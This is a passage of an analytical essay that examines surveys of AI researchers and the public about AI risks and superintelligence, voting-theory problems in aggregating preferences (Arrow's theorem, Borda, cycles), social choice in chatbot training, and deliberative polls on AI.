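O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found a similar pattern with a larger and more academic sample. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed the answers of 4,260, or 4.3 per cent. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They took some questions from a 2023 survey of the British public. Among researchers, 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of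 researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

The two groups mostly agreed on harms. Both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, but those in Britain answered much like the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a study by Bao and others, which found that 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public. Experts thus seem to recognise the dangers and to differ from the public mainly in seeing more benefits.

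In these studies, the closest thing to a question about the long-run future is a set of questions about AIs that can feel. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers and 825 American adults the same questions in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, from which one can see or hear things and feel pleasure or pain. The response rate among researchers who received the invitation was 6.2 per cent, and the invitation did not reveal the topic.

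The forecasts of the two groups were strikingly close. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that such AI would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. But opinions about what to do differed widely:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers who agree (%) | Public who agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17 | 41 |
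| Governments should regulate it now | 41 | 66 |
| Developers should begin putting safeguards in place now | 68 | 85 |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without such experience | 46 | 59 |
| It should have computing rights, such as access to energy and maintenance | 35 | 49 |

Two thirds of researchers also disagreed with a government ban, while 41 per cent of the public disagreed and 31 per cent agreed. Each person saw a random half of the policy statements, so only about 290 researchers answered each one, but gaps of 17 to 25 points are too large for chance to explain. The true gaps may be larger, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample through Prolific, whose users were less afraid of AI and less supportive of a ban than the Sentience Institute's main sample.

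The public was more cautious about building such AIs, but also more willing to give computing rights to any that exist. Here too, the expert view depends on which experts are surveyed. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* leaned slightly towards a temporary moratorium, a position far from that of most technical researchers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

For many years, most headlines about what AI researchers think have come from surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. Most of the questions asked for forecasts, and small changes to the questions changed the answers a lot.

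Question wording had its largest effect on forecasts of when machines would be able to outperform people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *task*, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents who had to name a year for a given probability also expected machines to master all tasks in 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who had to give a probability for a given year.

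Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This range reflects differences in substance as well as framing, since one question, for example, asked only about the next hundred years. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

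Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders who have supported campaigns about extinction risk.

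Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and that about 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it. This means few people can have left in protest at the questions. Much of the funding went to paying respondents, to attract people who had no interest in the subject. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer on extinction as the whole sample, 5 per cent.

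That last point is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result, but it also makes the result less impressive as expert opinion. If people who can't remember thinking about the question, or have discussed it only a few times, give the same answer as everyone else, their technical knowledge probably has little effect on the answer. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Grace's reply to objections like van Erven's is more modest and more convincing. She says people often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false.

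AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but had collected the answers in December 2024:

| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment: median | 5% | 10% |
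| Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median exaggerates how much researchers changed their minds. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and 51 per cent of the 2024 respondents gave 10 per cent or more, so the median would have been below 10 per cent if slightly fewer had done so.

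Some people also leave out half of the question when they repeat the result. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on a Washington State television programme that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). But the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people might survive without any say over their future.

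AI Impacts asked researchers which global speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34 per cent said faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. In AP-NORC's poll of September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. The questions were different, but the gap between the survey dates probably matters little for the public's answers, since similar majorities of Americans wanted AI to slow down in 2023 and 2026.

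It is unclear whether researchers have become more cautious since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than 9 points, so the poll is no evidence of a change.

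O'Donovan and colleagues found in their survey that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI, and they take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology. But the figure would be zero even if every researcher ranked existential risk second, behind misinformation. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys are consistent with researchers worrying more about misinformation but not dismissing existential risk.

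### What the employees' letter can show

AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies, which publish less at conferences than they used to. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

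This is a cautious policy attitude. The employees who signed the letter asked for the means to slow AI down, not for anyone to use them yet. Like support for a slowdown, a signature doesn't show whether an employee wants superintelligence. She may only want the ability to slow AI down, and expect never to need it.

We also can't work out what share of employees agree from the number of signatures alone. We would need to know how many employees could have signed and what fraction of supporters did. Suppose 20,000 people could have signed. If every supporter signed, support was 5.5 per cent. If only one supporter in ten signed, because the rest never saw the letter or feared for their careers, support was 55 per cent. Opponents had nowhere to sign, so we can't compare the two sides either.

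About nine in ten people ignored the AI Impacts survey, and the researchers who told it in 2024 that the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent or more make up only about 4 per cent of those it emailed. But people's decision to take part had much less to do with their opinion than a decision to sign a letter does, because AI Impacts wrote to everyone on its list without revealing the topic, and people could answer either way.

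Self-selection can greatly affect such answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to a Harvard audience at an event on the subject. The audience's median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

Individual employees sometimes speak for all their colleagues. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His statement is good evidence of what he heard at work, but people who are about to resign over a danger probably talk most with colleagues who share their worry. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*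 describes filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees, several of whom put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The non-profit that made the films admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Because the sample is small, the interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how common each view is.

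### Where the gap comes from

Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more, because hopeful people choose to work on AI, because they profit from it, or because they value different things.

Knowledge must explain some of the gap. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 62 per cent of experts but only 33 per cent of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, and experts are more likely to have followed the progress of self-driving vehicles. But experts were the more pessimistic group in that example, and Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened as they learned more about it between 2024 and 2026, so knowledge doesn't seem to make people more hopeful about AI in general. The two groups also made nearly the same forecasts about AIs with subjective experience but disagreed about whether anyone should build them.

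Selection into the field probably matters, but these surveys can't measure it. Somebody who thinks AI will do more harm than good is unlikely to spend six years on a doctorate in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that, for similar reasons, expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers could test this by asking students about AI before they choose a subject and again ten years later. If the future AI researchers were already much more hopeful than other students at 18, their training would explain little of the difference.

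Part of the gap between experts and the public arises because most AI experts are men, and men are more hopeful about AI. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent of male experts and 36 per cent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half of the experts had been women, and each sex had answered as it did, the total would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56, narrowing the 39-point gap by roughly 6 points. Even female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, of whom 22 per cent expected a positive effect.

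The effect of financial interest is clearest in opinions about companies. Of the experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the 59 per cent Pew found among the public. Among experts at private companies, the figure was 39 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25 per cent of the researchers in industry would let companies train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public, while academics sided with the public.

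This doesn't prove that salaries change employees' views. People who trust AI companies are more willing to work for them, and employees may know of safety work that outsiders never see. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why some employees warn that their own products could kill everyone, though some sceptics reply that such warnings lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the employees in the filmed interviews, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

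The public was 24 points more likely than researchers to say that developers should never build AIs that can feel, but only 13 points more likely to think such AIs dangerous. Different values may therefore explain the disagreement about building them. Perhaps researchers put more weight on discovery, or dislike restrictions on their own work. But the public may also fear worse dangers than researchers do, which a question about whether something is "more dangerous" would not measure.

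A pollster who wanted to compare only the two groups' values would have to ask both to assume the same facts. For example, she could ask them to assume that a superintelligence would cure most diseases and treat people kindly, but that humans could never again overrule it, and then ask whether they would want it to exist. If people accepted these assumptions, different forecasts about disease, kindness or control could not explain any remaining gap between the groups. None of the surveys of experts described here asked such a question.

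## Turning individual answers into a collective preference

A pollster has to combine individual answers before she can say what "people" want, even if she asked the right question and everyone answered sincerely. Several methods are reasonable, and the same answers can produce a different winner under each.

### One set of answers, three winners

Suppose 100 people rank three futures. In the first, nobody builds superintelligence. In the second, humans use it as a tool. In the third, humans and AIs coexist and neither rules the other.

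| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No superintelligence | Tool | Coexistence |
| 35 | Coexistence | Tool | No superintelligence |
| 25 | Tool | Coexistence | No superintelligence |

If the pollster counts only first choices, "no superintelligence" wins with 40 votes.

She could instead eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer each of its votes to that voter's next choice, as Australia does in elections to its lower house. This eliminates "tool", and once its 25 votes are transferred, coexistence beats "no superintelligence" by 60 to 40.

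If she compares the options two at a time, "tool" wins, beating "no superintelligence" 60 to 40 and coexistence 65 to 35. "No superintelligence" has the most first choices but loses to both of its rivals. Jean-Charles de Borda noticed in the 18th century that counting first choices can pick an option that would lose to each of the others one-on-one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

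A survey that records only first choices leaves all this out. If the other 60 people had all ranked "no superintelligence" second, that option would have won by all three methods, but the survey's totals would still be 40, 35 and 25. Similarly, FLI's 2025 poll shows how many Americans said "never" to superhuman AI, but not how many of the others would choose "never" over development at full speed.

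The economist Eric Maskin, writing for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, argues that the pairwise winner has the best democratic claim. Others prefer Borda's method, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Theorists have not settled this dispute, but in our example "tool" wins under both methods. It gets 125 Borda points, compared with 95 for coexistence and 80 for "no superintelligence".

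The list of options can also decide the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group of diners, 52 per cent of whom prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. If our pollster listed a global treaty and national bans as two ways to avoid superintelligence, and the 40 people split evenly between them, coexistence would win on first choices. People willing to live under AI rule could have split their votes five ways on Tegmark's list of 12 scenarios.

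Borda's method has the opposite weakness. If the pollster added two near-copies of "no superintelligence" and everyone ranked them directly below the original, the original would win by 280 points to 245 for "tool", because the copies would push "tool" further down the lists of people who prefer the original. Pairwise comparison avoids both problems here, since "tool" would still beat every version by 60 to 40.

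### Majority cycles

However, pairwise comparison does not always produce a winner. Consider three people:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No superintelligence | Tool | Coexistence |
| Ben | Tool | Coexistence | No superintelligence |
| Chloe | Coexistence | No superintelligence | Tool |

Ana and Chloe prefer "no superintelligence" to "tool", Ana and Ben prefer "tool" to coexistence, and Ben and Chloe prefer coexistence to "no superintelligence". Whatever the group chooses, two of its three members would rather have something else. If they vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

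The 100 people in the first example avoid such a cycle because they all place the futures on a line, with "tool" in the middle, and like a future less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have such preferences, pairwise majorities never form a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle wins (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains the result). With 100 people there are two in the middle, and both favour "tool".

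Chloe doesn't fit this pattern. She may believe that a superintelligence would be sentient and that using it as a tool would be slavery, so she would rather have no superintelligence than an enslaved one. If 11 of the 35 supporters of coexistence agreed with her, "no superintelligence" would beat "tool" by 51 to 49. "Tool" would still beat coexistence, and coexistence would still beat "no superintelligence", so the majorities would form a cycle. A modest disagreement about the moral standing of AIs could therefore leave the public without a consistent majority view. Pollsters would need to ask for complete rankings to find out how likely this is.

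Results for two pairs of options can't rule out a cycle either. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 66 per cent preferred mandatory standards to a ban and 63 per cent preferred a ban to no regulation. Most people very probably prefer standards to no regulation, but the two results guarantee this only for those who hold both views, who could be as few as 29 per cent.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking could avoid trouble of this kind. In their modern form, his conditions are:

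- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preferences the group must follow whatever everyone else wants.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

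Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows. Borda's method fails the independence condition. Among our 100 people, it puts coexistence ahead of "no superintelligence" by 95 points to 80. If all 35 supporters of coexistence moved "tool" from second place to last, "no superintelligence" would gain 35 points and lead by 115 to 95, even though nobody had changed their mind about which of the two was better.

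The theorem shows only that no method works for every *possible* combination of rankings, and real opinions may be much easier to combine. It therefore doesn't justify the political scientist William Riker's conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which would make "what people want from AI" equally incoherent. If 90 of 100 people put the same one of our three futures first, it would win by every method described so far. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, so it doesn't undermine FLI's finding that most voters preferred its statement on human control to the rival one.

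Arrow's theorem also doesn't make all methods equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the independence condition has to be weakened. This seems a small loss, since people's views of a third option can be relevant. For example, how the 35 supporters of coexistence feel about "tool" is evidence of what they value. But several methods remain once we weaken the condition, and somebody still has to choose between them.

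### Packages and single issues

A package can also win a majority vote even if most voters disagree with it on each issue. Suppose five people compare two futures. In package X, an AI governs, AIs have legal rights, and people may upload their minds to computers. In package Y, humans govern, AIs have no legal rights, and nobody may upload their mind. Each person votes for the package they prefer on most issues.

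| Person | Who governs | Rights for AIs | Uploading | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Result** | **Y, 3–2** | **Y, 3–2** | **Y, 3–2** | **X, 3–2** |

Most of these people chose the future in which an AI governs, although most of them want humans to govern. This result, known as Ostrogorski's paradox, arises because X's supporters agree with X on only two of the three issues, while Y's supporters agree with Y on all three.

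These five people could also end up back where they started by changing one issue at a time. Starting from X, three of them would vote to put humans in charge, then three would vote to remove AIs' legal rights, and then three would vote to forbid uploading. The result would be Y, and three of them would vote to return to X.

FLI's bundled statement did not cause such a reversal on human control, but we know this only because FLI also asked about human control separately, and a clear majority supported it. Separate questions have a drawback too, because a person's view on one issue may depend on another. For example, someone might want AIs to have legal rights only if humans govern, because she fears that nobody could remove an AI government that had rights. Her answer to a separate question about rights would then depend on which government she had in mind.

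### Intensity and vetoes

Rankings don't show how much people care. The 40 people who want no superintelligence may think that it would kill their children, while the other 60 may think that going without it would only mean slower progress in medicine. Suppose everyone rates each future from 0 to 100:

| People | No superintelligence | Tool | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 35 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
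| 25 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| **Average** | **76** | **61** | **52.5** |
| **Median** | **60** | **80** | **70** |

"No superintelligence" now has the highest average rating, although the implied rankings are unchanged and it still loses both pairwise contests. "Tool" has the highest median.

Someone who worries about majorities overriding minorities has a reason to prefer the average. But Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and his objection has some force for surveys, since one person's rating of 20 may express the same feeling as another's 40.

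Averages also reward exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who would honestly rate a chatbot's answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first can pull the average down to 4 by giving a 0, but the median stays at 6. Even with medians, people can sometimes help a favourite beat its rivals by overrating it. Similar tactics can work with rankings. Under the elimination method, the 40 opponents of superintelligence end up with coexistence, their least favourite future. If eight of them pretended that "tool" was their first choice, "no superintelligence" would be eliminated first and "tool" would win.

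The economist Glen Weyl's "quadratic voting" lets people show how strongly they feel about an issue by buying more votes on it. Casting *v* votes costs *v*² dollars, so five votes cost $25. Because the rich can afford more votes, a pollster could instead give everyone 100 credits, enough for ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four. But the votes would then show only how much a person cares about superintelligence relative to the other issues on the ballot, so the pollster couldn't use them to compare how much different people care about it.

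Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many people hold "protected" values, which they won't trade for anything else. One person may think it absolutely wrong to create minds that could replace us, while another may think it absolutely wrong to prevent such minds from existing. Their views would have infinite strength in opposite directions, and limiting that strength would misrepresent them both.

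Giving everyone a veto would take such convictions seriously. If each of the 100 people could strike out the future they liked least, only "tool" would survive, because nobody ranks it last. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, no future would survive. Among billions of people, somebody will object to any plan, so the outcome would depend on what happens when they can't agree. A single person could prevent superintelligence if building it required everyone's consent, or keep it legal if banning it did.

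### Social choice in the design of AI

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into group decisions, also bears on how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. When people disagree, the process has to combine their preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the standard version of this process ranks answers as Borda's method would. The process therefore shares that method's weakness with near-duplicates, which are common among a chatbot's possible answers.

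Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly how to combine people's preferences. Jurors could each rank the same answers, and developers could combine the rankings using a rule published before training begins. Developers could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative population. The choice of rule can change the winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three well-known rules pick three different winners from the same 23 ballots.

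One technical difficulty is that classical social choice theory assumes a list of separate options, while developers choose among settings for an enormous number of parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to avoid this difficulty for one class of problems.

Baum's criticism is more fundamental. One of his targets is a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Baum replies that society has no single overall view for an AI to discover. Designers can't avoid ethical choices by deferring to society, because they must first decide whom to count, how to measure those people's views and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI either, because it would need a procedure for making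 them, and the designers would have to choose that procedure.

Our example of 100 people supports Baum's claim about combining views, since designers could justify any of the three futures by choosing a suitable rule. But this isn't a strong reason to give up on public input. Designers who must follow a published rule have less power than those who build in their own values, and Baum accepts that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their views. Conitzer and colleagues agree that designers must decide whom to ask and how.

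A good rule for combining answers also can't protect against people who change the views that go into it, a danger Baum warns of in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. For instance, a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could make them more favourable to AI government, then cite their answers as a reason to introduce it.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that groups who disagree could each have their own AI, much as diners who can't agree might go to different restaurants. They acknowledge that this could divide people and lead to conflict between the AIs. Separate AIs may still work for chatbots, since a person can usually ignore a chatbot that someone else prefers. But this approach can't settle whether superintelligence should exist, because people who want a world without it can't have one if another group builds it.

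## Whether informed reflection would change the answers

Most people have probably given superintelligence very little thought before a pollster asks about it. If a weekend of reading and discussion would change many of their minds, even the fairest voting rule would be combining only their first impressions.

### Considered preferences

A considered preference is the one a person would hold after good information, discussion and reflection. Suppose Ruth tells a pollster that she rejects a future in which people merge with machines by connecting their brains to AI. Her first answer could also be her considered preference, because people often think hard about something and keep their original view. Whether to give considered preferences more authority than first answers is a separate question.

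An expert's answer can't stand in for Ruth's considered preference, because a neuroscientist who knows more about implants may care less about privacy than Ruth does. Her considered preference also differs from what she would want if somebody changed her values. If a company fitted Ruth with an implant in her sleep and it made her love having it, her approval wouldn't come from thinking it over. But honest reflection can change values too, as when someone reads about factory farming and starts to care about chickens. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask Ruth in advance which influences she would accept as a good way to make up her mind. She might accept a debate, or a month among people with implants, but refuse a drug. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help, because the implant would already have made her approve of it.

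### Reasons to doubt first answers

Ruth may lack relevant facts. Perhaps she assumes that surgeons could never remove the implant and that its maker could read her thoughts. Nobody can tell her today what implants will be like in 2060, but a researcher can ask what she would want if they were removable and private. If she still says no because she thinks a person's mind should be entirely her own, better facts about security won't change her answer.

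The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a harder problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach us things we can't learn in any other way, and some also change what we care about. In one of Paul's examples, your friends have become vampires and say they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they care about.

People usually decide by estimating how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Ruth can't do this for merging, because she can't know what it is like until she has done it. Suppose she rates her present life at 60 and a merged life at 10, but would rate the merged life at 90 once she was living it. It isn't obvious which rating of the merged life she should use. Paul suggests that people in this position ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

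Paul's argument weakens some objections to merging more than others. Ruth can't be sure that she would hate it, but she can say that she doesn't want to become someone who would love it, just as a person can refuse heroin without knowing how it feels. She can also object to what merging would do to people who refuse it. Those who say yes to merging know no more than she does about what it would be like, so the argument gives no reason to trust their answers over hers.

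People also adjust their wishes to what seems possible. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the political theorist Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences. He distinguished them from wishes that people deliberately train themselves to have. Ruth might reject merging because she assumes that only billionaires will be able to afford it. Or she might accept it in 2060 if every employer requires an implant by then, and tell herself that she never minded.

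A pollster could test for this by asking a random half of respondents to suppose that implants will become universal whatever anyone does, and the other half to suppose that society could easily do without them. If the first half liked merging more, some of them would probably be adapting their preferences to what they were told is inevitable. Many Americans who expect superhuman AI have not adapted, judging by how many in FLI's 2025 poll still answered "never" or "only once it is proven safe".

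Adaptation isn't always a mistake, either. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love a life she once dreaded may have learned what makes her life good. Ruth's change of heart in 2060 could be similar, but we couldn't tell from her answer alone.

### What happens when people get information and time

The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University uses deliberative polls to study how people change their minds. It surveys a sample of the public, gives participants briefing materials with arguments on both sides, and has them discuss proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Participants then answer the same questions again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating.

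In October 2023 the lab ran such a poll with Meta on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with 1,108 controls. People rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The last column of the table is the participants' change minus the controls' change, and an asterisk marks a result that chance could plausibly explain.

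| Proposal | Participants | Controls | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible, even if users don't know (Germany) | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.53 → 3.02 | −0.19* |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible if users know (Spain) | 5.38 → 6.27 | 5.35 → 5.55 | +0.70 |
| Let informed users do as they like with chatbots, including romance (Germany) | 3.77 → 4.31 | 4.83 → 4.76 | +0.60 |
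| Stop entertainment chatbots from answering other questions (United States) | 5.92 → 6.51 | 5.93 → 6.23 | +0.28* |

In the first row, German participants' support for undisclosed human-like chatbots fell by 0.69 points, but it also fell by about 0.50 points among the controls, who had no discussion, so the drop alone would overstate the effect of discussion. The result on romance is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants started more than a point below the controls. If part of that gap was due to chance, it would probably have shrunk without any discussion.

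Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons of this kind, covering 36 proposals in four countries. The difference in change was statistically significant in 30 of them, when chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11 of these significant results and the United States had four. The difference exceeded one point in only two comparisons. So deliberation changed some opinions, but most first answers changed little after a weekend of counterarguments.

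Much of the change seems to have come from people who initially had no opinion. American support for restricting entertainment chatbots rose from 43 to 58 per cent, while "don't know" answers fell from 24 to 13 per cent and opposition fell by less than three points. These people may have been forming a view for the first time, as we should expect when an issue is unfamiliar.

Differences in who chose to take part could still bias the comparison with the control group. About 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate took part, whereas 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey. People who will give up a weekend may be readier to change their minds than people who will only fill in a form.

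Opinions could also drift back after deliberation. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed more than 500 American voters about a year after they had deliberated on five national issues, along with a control group. The two groups differed significantly in their voting intentions. This is good evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects, although people can change how they vote and still forget what they concluded about a particular proposal.

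Some public exercises are designed to produce an agreed text, not to measure how opinions change. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which people take part in large online dialogues and GPT-4 turns their points of agreement into draft policy clauses. Experts and the public revise the draft before a final vote. In one of the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies", run with Anthropic in 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. National citizens' assemblies take longer. In 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends writing recommendations on AI. Strong support for a final text shows that people can agree on something, but not whether taking part changed what they wanted.

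### How far these topics are from the long run

Nobody appears to have held a deliberative poll on lasting relationships between humans and superintelligence. The events listed in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* concern generative AI, AI agents (systems that plan and act for a user) and the use of AI against unreliable information. At another event, described in the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. According to California 100, the lab had never asked about the "further future" in the more than 120 deliberative polls, across 50 countries, that it was involved in before its poll on the future of California.

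The discussions of AI agents come closest to the question of human control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum of 503 people in the United States and India, which the lab held with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Participants were wary of using agents for high-stakes medical or financial tasks. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they were more open to letting agents act independently if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's final approval. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* similarly reports that participants in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa viewed agents positively but wanted control over their interactions with them.

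These people favour a small-scale version of revocable delegation. But a traveller who insists on approving a flight booking can cancel a bad one, and she may have no view on whether humanity should keep an off-switch for a superintelligence.

We also can't assume that deliberation would make people keener on superintelligence, because it could move them either way, depending on what they learned. At the 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine points in each country, but they had spent the weekend discussing chatbot design rather than superintelligence. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study became more negative after reading articles on catastrophic risks.

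### Listing harms and benefits

A simpler way to encourage reflection is to have people list an AI's harms and benefits before they judge it. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried this with 295 Americans in *Particip-AI*. Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembles today's chatbots, and "Tech-X 10", a version five to ten years in the future with expert-level knowledge or better. They said whether each should exist, then chose one use for the technology. After describing the harms and benefits of developing that use, and of not developing it, they decided whether anyone should develop it.

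At the start, 86 per cent said Tech-X should exist and 85 per cent said the same of Tech-X 10. At the end, 83 per cent said their chosen use should go ahead. The first two figures concern a whole technology and the last concerns a single use of it, so the slightly lower final figure doesn't show that reflection reduced support.

Some people also answered the two questions differently, which the totals don't show. The published percentages imply that about 23 people accepted Tech-X but rejected their chosen use, while about 13 did the reverse. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have thought of a bad use for a technology they liked. To measure a shift in opinion, the researchers would have had to ask about the same use before and after the exercise.

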